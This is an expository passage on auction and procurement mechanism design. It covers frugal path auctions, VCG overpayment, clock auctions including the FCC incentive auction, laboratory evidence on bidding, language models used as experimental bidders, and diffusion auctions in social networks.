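The weights balance the risk of overpaying the single link against the risk of overpaying the nine links, so the buyer pays at most three times the benchmark whichever path wins. If the single link is free and the nine links cost 1 in total, the single link wins and receives 3, where VCG would have paid 1. The rule can also choose the more expensive path. If the single link costs 2.50 and the nine links cost 1 in total, the buyer takes the single link and pays 3. VCG would have chosen the nine links and paid 1 + 9 × 1.50 = 14.50.

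For two separate paths with s₁ and s₂ links, this rule has a frugality ratio of √(s₁s₂), while VCG's ratio is the larger of s₁ and s₂. When both paths have ten links, the two rules are identical and the ratio is 10.

In a general network, the buyer finds the two paths that share no links and have the lowest total bid, and ignores all other links. The points where these paths meet divide them into stretches, and the buyer applies the square-root rule to each stretch. In the network with points A, B, C and D, the buyer keeps the paths ABD and ACD and drops BC, although BC lies on the free path. Each remaining path costs 1, and the buyer pays 1 in total instead of 3. Karlin and colleagues proved that for every network without a monopoly, this method's frugality ratio is at most 2√2 times that of the best truthful rule.

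Chen, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques*, found a general way to choose the weights. After removing some agents, their rule draws a line between two agents if the buyer needs at least one of them. It then gives each agent a weight so that the weights of its neighbours add up to α times its own, with the same α for every agent. The weights are an eigenvector of the diagram's adjacency matrix, and α is its largest eigenvalue. The rule divides each bid by the agent's weight and picks the team with the lowest total.

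In the example with one link against nine, the single link has weight 1 and each of the nine has weight 1/3. The weights of the single link's neighbours add up to 3, three times its own weight. Each of the nine has one neighbour, with weight 1, which is also three times its own weight. So α is 3, and the scheme reproduces the square-root rule.

To see why this works, suppose one agent's cost equals its weight and all other costs are zero. That agent's neighbours all win, and each can ask for up to its own weight, so the buyer pays α times the one positive cost. This ratio is the same whichever agent has the positive cost, so no agent is a worse case than the others.

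Chen, Elkind and colleagues also proved that √(s₁s₂) is the best possible ratio for two separate paths under any truthful rule whose payments are not mathematically pathological. Their method extends to buying several paths at once. *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts* (Kempe, Salek and Moore, 2018) describes a similar rule with different weights. This rule has the best possible ratio for problems such as hiring guards at the junctions of a road network so that every road has a guard at at least one end. Its weights may take very long to compute, while those of Chen, Elkind and colleagues are always quick to compute but not always optimal.

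### When the buyer knows the likely costs

The guarantees above hold for the worst possible costs. If the buyer knows how costs are distributed, it can choose the path with the lowest total virtual cost and pay each winner its threshold. Elkind and colleagues proved that no other rule has a lower expected payment, even among rules under which honest bidding is only an equilibrium. Because this rule is truthful, it still overpays for some costs, but those costs are unlikely under the buyer's distribution.

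The saving comes from virtual costs rising faster than reported costs. If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most are low and a few are high, a cost of *x* has a virtual cost of eˣ + x − 1. A link that reports 1 has a virtual cost of 2.7, while one that reports 5 has a virtual cost of 152. A single link that tries to claim the whole gap between two paths therefore soon makes its path look too expensive.

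With two paths of *n* links each, the gap between their total costs grows like √n, because differences between independent link costs partly cancel out. VCG pays every winning link its own cost plus this gap. Under the optimal rule, the average payment to a link grows at most like the logarithm of *n*.

When link costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual cost is twice the cost, so the cheapest path also has the lowest virtual cost. The optimal rule is then VCG with each link's payment capped at 1. With 100 links on each path, the gap between the paths' costs averages about 3.3. VCG without the cap pays each link on the cheapest path that much above its cost, or roughly 370 in total for a path that costs about 48. The cap limits the total to 100. Elkind and colleagues show that even the optimal rule overpays by a constant fraction here.

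### Removing links before the auction

A buyer who knows the likely costs can also exclude some links and run VCG on the rest. *True Costs of Cheap Labor Are Hard to Measure* (Elkind, 2005) gives an example with three separate paths whose links all cost 1. If one path has 10 links and the other two have 20 each, VCG buys the short path and pays each of its links 11, for a total of 110. If the buyer removes one link of the short path, the two long paths tie and the buyer pays 20. The work now costs 20 instead of 10, but the buyer saves 90.

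The saving can reach a factor on the order of the number of links, but it never exceeds the number of links on the cheapest path. The buyer has to choose before the owners report their costs, because otherwise the owners could influence the choice.

Finding the best links to remove is NP-hard, even if every link costs 1 and the buyer knows this. Elkind proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a bill within a factor of nᵉ of the lowest, for some fixed *e* > 0, in networks of *n* points whose links work in both directions. The problem is manageable for networks built by joining smaller ones end to end or side by side, if the costs are small known whole numbers.

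### Giving up truthfulness

Core-selecting prices lower the payments to sellers in a tender, just as they raise bidders' payments in a sale. In *False-Name-Proof Mechanisms for Path Auctions in Social Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues require that no part of the winning path receive more than the buyer would have to pay to bypass it.

Suppose a path has two links that each cost 1. A spare copy of the first link costs 3, and a direct link that bypasses both costs 5. VCG pays the two links on the path 3 and 4, a total of 7, although the direct link costs only 5. In the core, the first link gets at most 3 and the two together get at most 5. Zhang and colleagues choose the core prices with the highest total and, among those, the ones closest to the VCG payments, which here are 2 and 3. They prove that no agent's core price exceeds its VCG payment.

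The first owner now has a reason to report 3 instead of 1, because the buyer must cover its report and would then pay it 3. The second could likewise report 4. But if both do this, their reports total 7 and the buyer takes the direct link. Staying close to the VCG payments makes the most an owner can gain by lying as small as any core-selecting rule can make it. These prices also limit what an owner can gain by posing as several people, which a later section covers.

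A simpler option is to pay the winners their bids. Immorlica, Karger and colleagues show in *First-Price Procurement Auctions* that competition may then fail to bring the price down. Suppose A can do a job alone at a cost of 1, B and C can do it together at a cost of 2 each, and D can do it alone at a cost of 6. If everyone else bids 6, A can bid just under 6 and win. B and C could beat this by bidding just under 3 each, but neither gains by lowering its bid alone.

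If groups can coordinate their bids, so that no group could profitably change them together, the buyer pays little more than

(cost of the cheapest two paths with no common links) − (cost of the cheapest path)

For the ten-link paths this is 21 − 10 = 11, compared with 20 under VCG. Immorlica and colleagues proved that VCG never pays less than this amount. To avoid relying on coordination, they also designed a version that gives small bonuses for low bids and occasionally picks another path at random, so that losing owners do best to bid close to their costs.

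Both results assume that the bidders know one another's costs. If they don't, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no individually rational rule can always pick the cheaper team and also pay no more than the next-best team costs. For example, suppose the buyer can use either links A and B together or a single rival link that costs 1. The costs of A and B are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the pair is cheaper when they add up to less than 1. A is like a seller, and B is like a buyer whose value is 1 minus B's cost. Paying the pair no more than 1 in total amounts to letting them trade without a subsidy, which is the case the theorem covers.

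### Measured overpayment

Real networks usually offer many detours, so VCG may overpay much less than in these examples. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2005), in *A BGP-based mechanism for lowest-cost routing*, computed VCG payments for traffic between pairs of the independently run networks that make up the Internet. They used a map of 5,773 networks and assumed that each charges for traffic passing through it and has a cost of 1. The average payment was 1.44, an overpayment of 44%. Karger and Nikolova (2004), in *VCG Overpayment in Random Graphs*, report that Feigenbaum and colleagues suggested competition keeps the figure low, because a high price invites another provider to build a link.

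The assumption of equal costs also lowers the figure. When every network costs 1, a detour with the same number of steps costs the same, so the winner gets no bonus. In the Internet study, 68% of the payments were exactly 1. If costs varied even slightly, most of these ties would disappear and the winners would receive a bonus.

Karger and Nikolova measured this effect by simulating VCG payments between all pairs of points in power-law networks, where a few points have very many links, as on the Internet. When every link cost 1, the overpayment stayed below about 50% and fell as the networks grew to 20,000 points. When costs were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, it was about 85% at every size from 100 to 4,000 points.

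More links can increase the overpayment. Karger and Nikolova proved that if each pair of points has a link with probability *p*, every link costs 1 and *p* is not too small, the expected overpayment is p/(2 − p) of the expected cost. Any two points then almost certainly have at least two routes of two links. If they also have a direct link, the buyer pays 2 for a route that costs 1. If they don't, two routes tie and the buyer pays exactly the cost, 2. Adding links gives more pairs a direct link, so the buyer overpays for more of them.

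Ratios like these can rise even as the price falls. In networks where every pair of points has a link with a random cost, the overpayment rose from 146% with 10 points to 516% with 450. But the buyer's average payment fell from 0.58 to 0.09, because the paths became much cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues compared VCG with their core-selecting prices on four social networks, where an advertiser might pay for a chain of contacts to a customer. They drew 3,000 random pairs of people from each network. They first set every link's cost to 1, then drew costs from the fees that 15,082 microbloggers had quoted on the advertising platform Weiboyi. The table gives the average payment above the cost of the path, as a percentage of that cost.

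| Network | VCG, every link costs 1 | VCG, quoted fees | Core-selecting prices, quoted fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 56% | 143% | 95% |
| Google+ | 19% | 139% | 120% |
| Twitter | 26% | 160% | 116% |
| Wikipedia votes | 26% | 187% | 150% |

Zhang and colleagues put the reduction in overpayment at about 20%. With quoted fees, it ranges from 14% on Google+ to 33% on Facebook. These figures assume that people report their costs honestly, which core-selecting prices do not guarantee. The most any owner on a path could gain by misreporting averaged 5 to 12% of the path's cost. The quoted fees are asking prices, so the bloggers' real costs may be lower and the overpayment higher.

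## Descending clock auctions and how people bid

Under the rules so far, sellers quote their costs in secret and have to trust that bidding honestly is in their interest. A buyer can reach a threshold payment without asking anyone for a cost by running a *descending clock auction*. The buyer offers each seller a price and lowers the offers in steps, and each seller only has to decide whether the current offer is still good enough.

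### How the clock works

1. The buyer announces an opening price for each seller. The prices may differ, and sellers who find theirs too low stay out.
2. In each round the buyer lowers some of the prices. A seller whose price falls either accepts the new one or leaves for good.
3. Before lowering a seller's price, the buyer checks whether it could still do without that seller, given who has already left. If it could not, it freezes the price.
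4. When it has frozen the price of every seller who remains, the buyer buys from them at those prices.

In the earlier tender, where contractors A, B and C had costs of 40, 55 and 70, the price starts high and falls. C leaves at 70 and B at 55. The buyer now needs A, so it freezes A's price at 55, which is also what A receives in the sealed auction.

A frozen price is always the seller's threshold. Until the buyer freezes A's price at 55, A behaves the same whether its cost is 30 or 50, so the other sellers see the same offers in both cases. A would therefore have been paid 55 with any cost below 55, and with a higher cost it would have left while the buyer could still do without it.

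Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, call these auctions *deferred-acceptance* auctions, because a seller who refuses a price is out immediately but the buyer accepts nobody until the end. They prove that a clock auction with honest sellers picks the same winners as a *greedy rejection* rule, in which the buyer repeatedly scores the remaining sellers and rejects the one with the highest score, until it can reject nobody else. A seller's score may never fall as its cost rises, but it may depend on the costs of sellers already rejected. They also prove that a clock auction can carry out every rule of this kind. The greedy auction of Lehmann and colleagues instead accepts the best bids first, and Milgrom and Segal show that it lacks some of the clock's advantages.

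### Clock prices and VCG prices

Milgrom and Segal compare the two with an example of three television stations and one channel. Stations 1 and 3 are far apart and can share the channel, but station 2 lies between them and would interfere with both. The buyer must buy out either station 2 or both of the others. Suppose it offers *q* each to stations 1 and 3, and 2*q* to station 2 because station 2 blocks two others, and then lowers *q*.

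| Values of stations 1, 2 and 3 | Clock auction buys | Clock auction pays | VCG buys | VCG pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 60, 10 | 1 and 3 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 1 and 3 | 50 + 40 = 90 |
| 40, 60, 30 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 70 |
| 40, 60, 10 | 2 | 80 | 1 and 3 | 50 + 20 = 70 |

In the top row, station 2 leaves when *q* reaches 30, and the buyer has to freeze the prices of the other two. VCG pays 50% more for the same stations because each of them receives the full saving from buying the pair. In the bottom row, the clock auction selects the wrong station. Station 1 leaves first, at 40, so the buyer has to take station 2, worth 60, off the air when it could have removed two stations worth 50 together.

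No choice of fixed weights prevents such mistakes for all values. Milgrom and Segal prove more generally that a clock auction can find the best set every time only if the sellers are *substitutes*, meaning that a rise in one seller's cost never makes the buyer drop another. Stations 1 and 3 are not substitutes, since the buyer wants both or neither. When the buyer can replace sellers one for one, a single falling price finds the efficient set and pays the VCG prices. Between these two cases, the loss depends on the problem. *Welfare Maximization with Deferred Acceptance Auctions in Reallocation Problems* (Kim 2015) gives clock rules that come close to the best result for some patterns of interference, for example when each station conflicts with only a few others.

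### Simplicity, privacy and groups

People may not recognize that they have a dominant strategy. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) introduced a stricter condition. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where another strategy would first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying with it. A mechanism in which everyone has such a strategy is *obviously strategy-proof*.

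A clock auction meets the condition. A seller can bid dishonestly by leaving while the price still exceeds its cost, which earns nothing, or by staying when the price is below its cost, which earns nothing or loses money. An honest seller never loses money. The seller only needs to know that its price cannot rise and that it can leave when the price falls. It does not need to understand or trust the buyer's formula.

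The sealed second-price auction fails the condition. If contractor A quotes 50 instead of its cost of 40, it gains 160 at best, when both rivals quote 200. If it quotes 40, it gains zero at worst. To see that 40 is still the better quote, A has to compare the two quotes for each combination of quotes its rivals might make. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) corrects a corner case in the theorem that, if each agent either wins or loses, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is some kind of clock auction. Prices in these auctions rise for buyers or fall for sellers.

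Milgrom and Segal add several other advantages:

- **Privacy:** A winner reveals only that its cost is below its final price. Any truthful procedure that gives winners this much privacy picks winners that some clock auction would also pick. Losers reveal more, because the price at which they leave shows roughly what their cost is.
- **Groups:** No group of sellers can change their bids together so that every member gains, because the first member to depart from honesty has nothing to gain. Under VCG, stations 1 and 3 in the top row could both report a value of zero and receive 60 each. The protection has a gap, since a loser can raise a winner's price at no cost to itself. If station 2 left at a price of 90 instead of 60, the other two would receive 45 each.
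- **Budgets:** A buyer who cannot afford the bill can go on lowering prices until it can, or until everybody has left. A buyer who cancels a VCG purchase that exceeds the budget gives sellers a reason to lie. With a budget of 80, the VCG bill of 90 in the top row would end the purchase. If station 1 reported 30 instead of 20, station 3 would receive only 30, the bill would fall to 80, and station 1 would sell at a profit of 30.

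All of this assumes that each seller has one thing to sell and only one way to sell it.

### The US incentive auction

In 2016–17 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, used a descending clock to buy broadcasting rights from television stations. It then moved the remaining stations into fewer channels, a step called *repacking*, and sold the cleared spectrum to mobile phone companies in an auction with rising prices.

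The FCC could not use VCG because it could not identify the most valuable set of stations that would fit into the remaining channels, and an approximate answer would not have helped. Milgrom and Segal, who advised the FCC, calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two totals used to compute a VCG payment would change that payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

Each station's offer was a common base price multiplied by the station's score. The score was proportional to

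√(people the station reached without interference × number of its interference constraints)

and the highest score was one million. The base price opened at 900, so the highest opening offer was $900 million. In each round it fell by 5% or by 9, whichever was more. A station with many interference constraints is hard to fit in, so a high offer encouraged it to sell. The population term lowered the offers to small stations, which would probably accept less. This follows Myerson's reasoning about virtual costs, and owners of small stations campaigned against it.

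Before it processed a station's bid, the FCC had to check whether that station could still be assigned a channel alongside all the stations that had left the auction. The assignment had to satisfy more than a million constraints, and the FCC had to run this check about 75,000 times. It used a program called SATFC, which solved more than 99% of these problems within two seconds in simulations. If the program ran out of time, the FCC assumed that the station did not fit and froze its price. If that assumption was wrong, the FCC could pay too much or buy a station it did not need, but no station had a reason to bid dishonestly as a result.

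The FCC started with a high spectrum target and lowered it whenever the phone companies offered less than the stations wanted. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives the totals for each stage.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Payments to stations | Phone companies' offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
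| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Of the 2,194 eligible stations, 1,029 took part and 175 sold. Of the sellers, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a less desirable band. Stations in ten local markets received three quarters of the money, and more than $7 billion went to the US Treasury.

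### Simulating other designs

Milgrom and Segal compared the clock auction with VCG on 202 stations in and around New York, a problem small enough to solve exactly. In five simulations with honest bidders, the stations that the clock auction removed were worth 5% more on average than those removed in the efficient solution, and 10% more at worst. The clock auction paid the stations 24% less than VCG on average. It took 1.5 hours of computing time, compared with more than 90 days for VCG.

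In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2023) simulated the national auction, changing one part of the design at a time. They drew the stations' values from two models, one based on station finances and sale prices and the other on bids the FCC published two years after the auction. The table shows how much each change added to the payments and to the value of the stations removed. All three comparisons include the lower-frequency VHF band.

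| Change | Payments, finance model | Payments, bid model | Value removed, finance model | Value removed, bid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repack only the main (UHF) band instead of the VHF band as well | +23% | +32% | +5% | +12% |
| Run four stages instead of starting at the final target | +50% | +19% | +26% | +14% |
| Give every station the same score | about +50% | −12% | about +25% | −6% |

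Extra stages are harmful because a station that leaves in an early stage is guaranteed a channel in all later ones, even if lowering the target makes a better combination possible. Newman and colleagues propose holding the sale to phone companies first and stopping the purchase as soon as its cost exceeds the revenue. In simulations, this came within about 1% of an auction that starts at the right target. In the real auction, payments to frozen stations passed $50 billion in the first round, more than twice what the phone companies later offered, but the stage ran for another month.

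The case for scoring depends on the model of values. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of 218 stations, found that scoring cut payments by 31%, but it used the finance model, as did the comparison with VCG. Under the bid model, every alternative did better than the FCC's formula. The benefit of good software is much clearer. Newman and colleagues found that replacing SATFC with the best general-purpose program raised both payments and the value removed by 22% to 45% under either model.

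Adding the VHF band made bidding more complicated. Stations could bid to move there for a smaller payment, so they no longer had an obviously dominant strategy. The simulations assume that they took the best offer in each round.

### Owners who hold stations back

Many owners had more than one station to sell. Doraszelski and colleagues show why this matters with an example of three stations, only one of which can stay on the air. Firm 1 owns stations worth 100 and 300, firm 2 owns one worth 500, and the auction offers the same price for each, starting at 900.

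If everyone bids honestly, firm 2's station leaves the auction at 500. The buyer pays firm 1 500 for each of its stations, and firm 1 gains 400 + 200 = 600. But firm 1 can refuse the opening price for its station worth 300. The other two stations then no longer fit, so the buyer freezes both at 900. Firm 1 gains 800 on the station it sells and keeps the other, and the buyer pays 1,800 instead of 1,000. Holding back is profitable because it raises the price of the station firm 1 sells by 400, while firm 1 gives up only 200 in profit on the other.

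This could happen often, because 1,368 of the 1,670 stations in the main band that Doraszelski and colleagues studied belonged to owners with several stations. They estimated each station's value and simulated the auction with and without withholding. Withholding raised total payments by 42.4% at the first target of 126 MHz and by 13.5% at the final target of 84 MHz. Owners of a single station gained almost as much as the others, because they received the higher prices without giving up any sales.

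The simulations behind these figures also predict much lower payments than the FCC made. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to their assumptions that every eligible station took part and that owners withheld stations only within one local market. Relaxing these assumptions raises the simulated payments, so the researchers regard their estimates of the effect of withholding as too low.

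Actual bids and sales fit the theory but do not prove it. For stations valued as going businesses, independent owners left the auction at prices that rose about one for one with the estimated values, as honest bidding implies. Three private equity firms had bought 48 stations before the auction for at least $380 million. They sold 19 of them to the FCC, mostly at large profits, and sold another 26 at a loss soon after the auction. The firms may have held those 26 back on purpose, or the prices offered for them may have fallen too low before the FCC needed them.

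Doraszelski and colleagues also tested a rule that stops owners from withdrawing only the stations that would have earned little anyway. It removed 71% to 89% of the increase in payments.

### Sealed bids in the laboratory

Economists have tested second-price auctions in the laboratory since the 1980s. The experimenter assigns each participant a private value for an imaginary object and pays the winner that value minus the price, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Many participants nevertheless bid more than their value. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that prices averaged about 11% above what honest bids would have produced. In a later experiment by Kagel and Levin, nearly two thirds of bids exceeded the bidder's value and less than a third equaled it. In auctions with an openly rising price, participants soon learned to stop bidding at their value.

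One reason may be that overbidding loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between the bidder's value and bid. This seldom happens, so bidders learn little from experience.

Clarke's pivotal rule for public goods has the same weakness. In the earlier road example, the third resident, who would lose 10, could claim a loss of 19 or a gain of 100 without changing the decision or paying anything. When Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac tested the rule in the laboratory, most participants did not report their real values. Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori found in 2001 that more people were honest when they received a detailed table showing what each possible report would earn them.

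Timothy Cason and colleagues tested this explanation in 2006 by comparing the pivotal rule, which has many equilibria in which people misreport, with another truthful rule whose only equilibrium is honesty. Participants chose their dominant strategy clearly more often under the second rule.

### Why clocks help

Li's experiment tested the theory of obviousness with 144 people in 36 groups of four. Half the groups bid in sealed second-price auctions and half in rising-clock auctions, where honest bidding leads to the same winner and price. The clock groups came significantly closer to the honest outcome.

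The two formats differ in more than obviousness. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, discuss the same comparison. In their experiment they repeated Li's study and added three intermediate formats, so as to separate three changes:

1. Participants submit a sealed bid and then watch a clock rise to the price at which the auction ends.
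2. Participants bid on the clock itself by deciding when to leave.
3. Participants also see when their rivals leave.

Obvious dominance starts with the second change, because that is when bidders can first respond to one price at a time. This change did not significantly affect behaviour, but the other two had large effects.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) reports that showing bidders a clock, without changing the rules of the sealed auction, removes about half of the gap between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Obviousness cannot explain this half, because the game is the same with or without the clock. The paper's explanation is that a clock draws attention to one price after another, and at each price the bidder can ask whether going slightly higher would be an improvement, whereas a bidder in a sealed auction submits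 a single number and isn't prompted to compare it with anything.

Results from a different kind of problem also count against obviousness as the whole explanation. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, studied rationing, where an organiser divides a fixed amount among people who each have an ideal share. They compared four ways of reaching the same division:

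| Procedure | Result compared with simply reporting one's ideal share |
|---|---|
| The same reports, with feedback on provisional choices before they become final | Much better |
| Participants report one after another, without a dominant strategy | Slightly better |
| An obviously strategy-proof procedure | No better |

If feedback matters this much, a buyer who must use sealed quotes might gain a good deal by showing sellers what each quote would earn them against various rival quotes. Clock auctions have other advantages, such as the privacy of winners, regardless of why people bid well in them.

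### Language models as bidders

Researchers have begun to repeat these experiments with language models in place of people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) had models bid in sealed first-price and second-price auctions and in clock auctions whose price rose by 0.50 at a time. The ranking of the formats was the same as among people. The paper also tested a version of the sealed second-price auction that changed only the wording, telling bidders that their bid would act as an automatic exit point on an imaginary rising clock.

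*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) focuses on such differences in presentation. Three models bid for an object, each with a value drawn at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 49. In the clock version, they do not learn when a rival leaves, so they lack the information from rivals that helped Li's participants. In the sealed version, some prompts lead the model through the possible cases or ask it to consider the worst case for each bid. Another describes the payment as a "price to win" that the other bids determine, and so makes explicit that the bidder's own bid has no influence on it.

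Experiments of this kind are cheap to repeat with many wordings, so a designer could use them to choose instructions before testing them on people. But a model's training data may include the second-price auction and the advice to bid one's value. If a model bids well in a textbook auction, that is therefore weak evidence that it, or a person, would recognise a dominant strategy in an unfamiliar one.

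## Selling through a network of buyers who invite one another

All the rules so far assume a fixed list of participants, but a seller may gain more by adding bidders than by improving the auction's design. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller with two bidders earns 5/12 on average with the best reserve price, while a plain second-price auction with three bidders earns 1/2. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that if values are independent draws from one well-behaved distribution, a second-price auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much on average as the best auction without that bidder. But the seller may not know any more buyers, and the buyers who do would be inviting their own rivals.

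In *Mechanism Design in Social Networks*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2017) proposed the first auction that pays buyers for inviting other buyers, but only to the extent that their invitations change the outcome.

### Bids and invitations

A seller has one object and can tell only the buyers it knows. Each buyer who hears of the sale makes a bid and chooses which of its own acquaintances to invite, and those people can do the same. A buyer's report therefore has two parts, a bid and a list of invited neighbours. A *diffusion auction* is a rule that chooses a winner and payments from these reports. Invitations are free, and buyers can leave out people they know but cannot make people up. (A later section drops the second assumption.)

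In this setting, a rule is truthful if bidding their real value and inviting everyone they know is a dominant strategy for every buyer. A rule is individually rational if a buyer who bids their real value never loses money, however few people they invite.

Suppose the seller knows A, who values the object at 3, and D, who values it at 4. A knows E (5) and B (6), and B knows C (9). A second-price auction between A and D sells the object to D for 3. If the seller let buyers invite others and ran the same auction among everyone who came, B would not invite C, because B would win without C and pay 5, for a gain of 1, but would lose to C and gain nothing if C took part.

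A buyer is a *critical node* for a second buyer if every chain of invitations from the seller to the second passes through the first. Here A is critical for B, C and E, and B is critical for C. A buyer's *critical sequence* lists its critical nodes in the order the news reaches them, followed by the buyer itself, so C's critical sequence is A, B, C. These sequences depend on the invitations people actually send. If D also invited B, A would no longer be critical for B or C.

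### VCG payments on a network

If A had stayed out of this sale, B, C and E would never have heard of it, so the organiser must remove them along with A when it calculates A's VCG payment. Let h(*i*) be the highest bid among the buyers who would still hear of the sale without buyer *i*, or zero if there are none. This is the Clarke term adapted to a network. In the example, h(A) = 4, h(B) = 5 and h(C) = 6.

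The organiser cannot remove B from the comparison and keep C, because B's payment would then be 9 − 9 = 0, and B would gain nothing by inviting C but 1 by hiding it. In a Groves scheme, the comparison term may not depend on the agent's own report, which here includes its invitations.

Let W be the highest bid. The highest bidder *m* wins and pays h(m). Every other buyer *i* pays h(i) − W, which is zero if *m* would have heard of the sale without *i*, and negative if *i* is critical to *m* hearing of it. C pays 6, B receives 9 − 5 = 4 and A receives 9 − 4 = 5.

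Li and colleagues prove in two steps that this rule is truthful.

1. Hold a buyer's invitations fixed. The rule is then an ordinary Groves scheme, so the honest bid is best.
2. Hold the honest bid fixed. The buyer's gain is W − h(i). Its invitations cannot change h(i), which describes the sale without it. An extra invitation can only add bidders, so W can rise but never fall.

An honest bidder never ends up worse off, since W is at least h(i). But the seller collects 6 and pays out 9, a deficit of 3.

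The deficit can be far larger. Suppose ℓ buyers are in a line, the seller knows only the first, and everybody values the object at zero except the last, who values it at 1. The last buyer wins and pays nothing, because nobody else bids above zero. Each of the other ℓ − 1 buyers receives 1, because removing any one of them would stop the news from reaching the last buyer. The seller's revenue is −(ℓ − 1). VCG overpaid the links of a path in the same way. A seller who ignored the network and dealt only with the first buyer would at least break even.

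### The information diffusion mechanism

To avoid the deficit, Li and colleagues designed the *information diffusion mechanism* (IDM), which sometimes sells to someone other than the highest bidder. The highest bidder's critical sequence consists of buyers 1, 2, …, *m*, in order.

1. Start with buyer 1 and move along the sequence. Buyer *i* wins if its bid equals h(i + 1), which means that it would be the highest bidder if the next buyer in the sequence were absent. The first buyer to pass this test gets the object. If nobody before *m* passes, *m* wins.
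2. The winner *w* pays h(w).
3. Each buyer *i* before the winner pays h(i) − h(i + 1). This is never positive, because removing a later buyer in the sequence removes fewer people. The seller therefore pays buyer *i* the difference.
4. Nobody else pays or receives anything.

The rule works like a chain of resales. A buys the object for 4, the highest bid without A, and resells it to B for 5, the highest bid without B. If B resold it to C, the price would be 6, the highest bid without C. B bid exactly that, so B keeps the object.

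The table shows every payment in the example. A negative number is money that the seller pays to the buyer.

| Buyer | Value | Who drops out without this buyer | h | Second-price auction, A and D only | VCG | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | A, B, C, E | 4 | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| B | 6 | B, C | 5 | not invited | −4 | 5 (wins) |
| C | 9 | C | 6 | not invited | 6 (wins) | 0 |
| D | 4 | D | 9 | 3 (wins) | 0 | 0 |
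| E | 5 | E | 9 | not invited | 0 | 0 |
| Seller's revenue | | | | 3 | −3 | 4 |

The seller's revenue is always h(1), the highest bid among the buyers who can hear of the sale without the first critical node. To see this, add up the payments:

[h(1) − h(2)] + [h(2) − h(3)] + … + [h(w − 1) − h(w)] + h(w) = h(1)

Every term except h(1) cancels. In the example, h(1) is D's bid of 4. The revenue is never negative and is at least what a second-price auction among the seller's own acquaintances would earn. This is because at most one of those acquaintances is buyer 1, so the highest bid among the others is at least the second-highest bid in the whole group.

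On the same network, VCG payments total h(1) minus the sum of W − h(i) over the later buyers in the sequence, so VCG can never earn the seller more than IDM. In the example, the total is 4 − (9 − 5) − (9 − 6) = −3.

The argument for honest bidding depends on where a buyer stands.

- **Before the winner (A):** The buyer gains h(i + 1) − h(i), and its own bid affects neither number. It could overbid and win, but it would then gain only its value minus h(i), which is less because its value is below h(i + 1).
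- **The winner (B):** The price h(w) does not depend on the winner's bid. By bidding less, B could at most become a reseller. The price it received would then be the best remaining bid, which is below its own value.
- **After the winner (C):** The procedure stops before it reaches this buyer, so C cannot change anything.
- **Off the sequence (D and E):** The only way to change the outcome is to outbid C. The price would then be 9, more than the object is worth to either of them.

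Agent i's invitations cannot change h(i), but they can raise h(i + 1), which raises i's reward if i resells. If A had not invited E, the best bid without B would have been 4 instead of 5, and A would have earned nothing. B earns 1 whether or not it invites C, so inviting is a dominant strategy for B only in the weak sense that it does not make B worse off.

IDM gives up efficiency to earn its revenue. C values the object at 9 but would not get it even with a bid of 100. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which four buyers in a line value the object at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The first buyer would be the highest bidder if the second were absent, so it gets the object for nothing, although the last buyer values it five times as much. As the next section explains, no fixed rule that is truthful, individually rational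 and free of deficits can guarantee any share of the highest value.

### Critical diffusion mechanisms

Under IDM, A receives 1 because E's bid of 5 remains when B is absent. A seller might object that E also came through A, and that a reward for bringing B should not rise with E's bid. *Diffusion and Auction on Graphs* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2019) places IDM in a larger class, the *critical diffusion mechanisms*, which differ in how they address this objection.

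For each buyer *i* on the highest bidder's critical sequence, the seller fixes a rule for deleting some of the links through which the news travels. Let g(i) be the highest bid among the buyers who can still hear of the sale after the deletion. Buyer *i* wins if its bid equals g(i), and then pays h(i). Otherwise it pays h(i) − g(i) and the procedure moves on to the next buyer. The rule for deleting links has to meet three conditions:

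1. The deletion cuts off the next buyer in the sequence.
2. The choice of links does not depend on the reports of the next buyer or of anyone for whom that buyer is critical.
3. If buyer *i* invites more people, the set of buyers who remain after the deletion never shrinks.

The second condition prevents buyers further down the chain from influencing whether *i* wins or what *i* pays. The third ensures that inviting more people never lowers *i*'s reward.

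IDM deletes only the links that lead into the next buyer, so g(i) = h(i + 1). The first condition implies that g(i) can never be higher than this, because anyone who remains after the deletion can hear of the sale without the next buyer. The seller's revenue is

h(1) + the sum of h(i + 1) − g(i) over all buyers *i* before the winner

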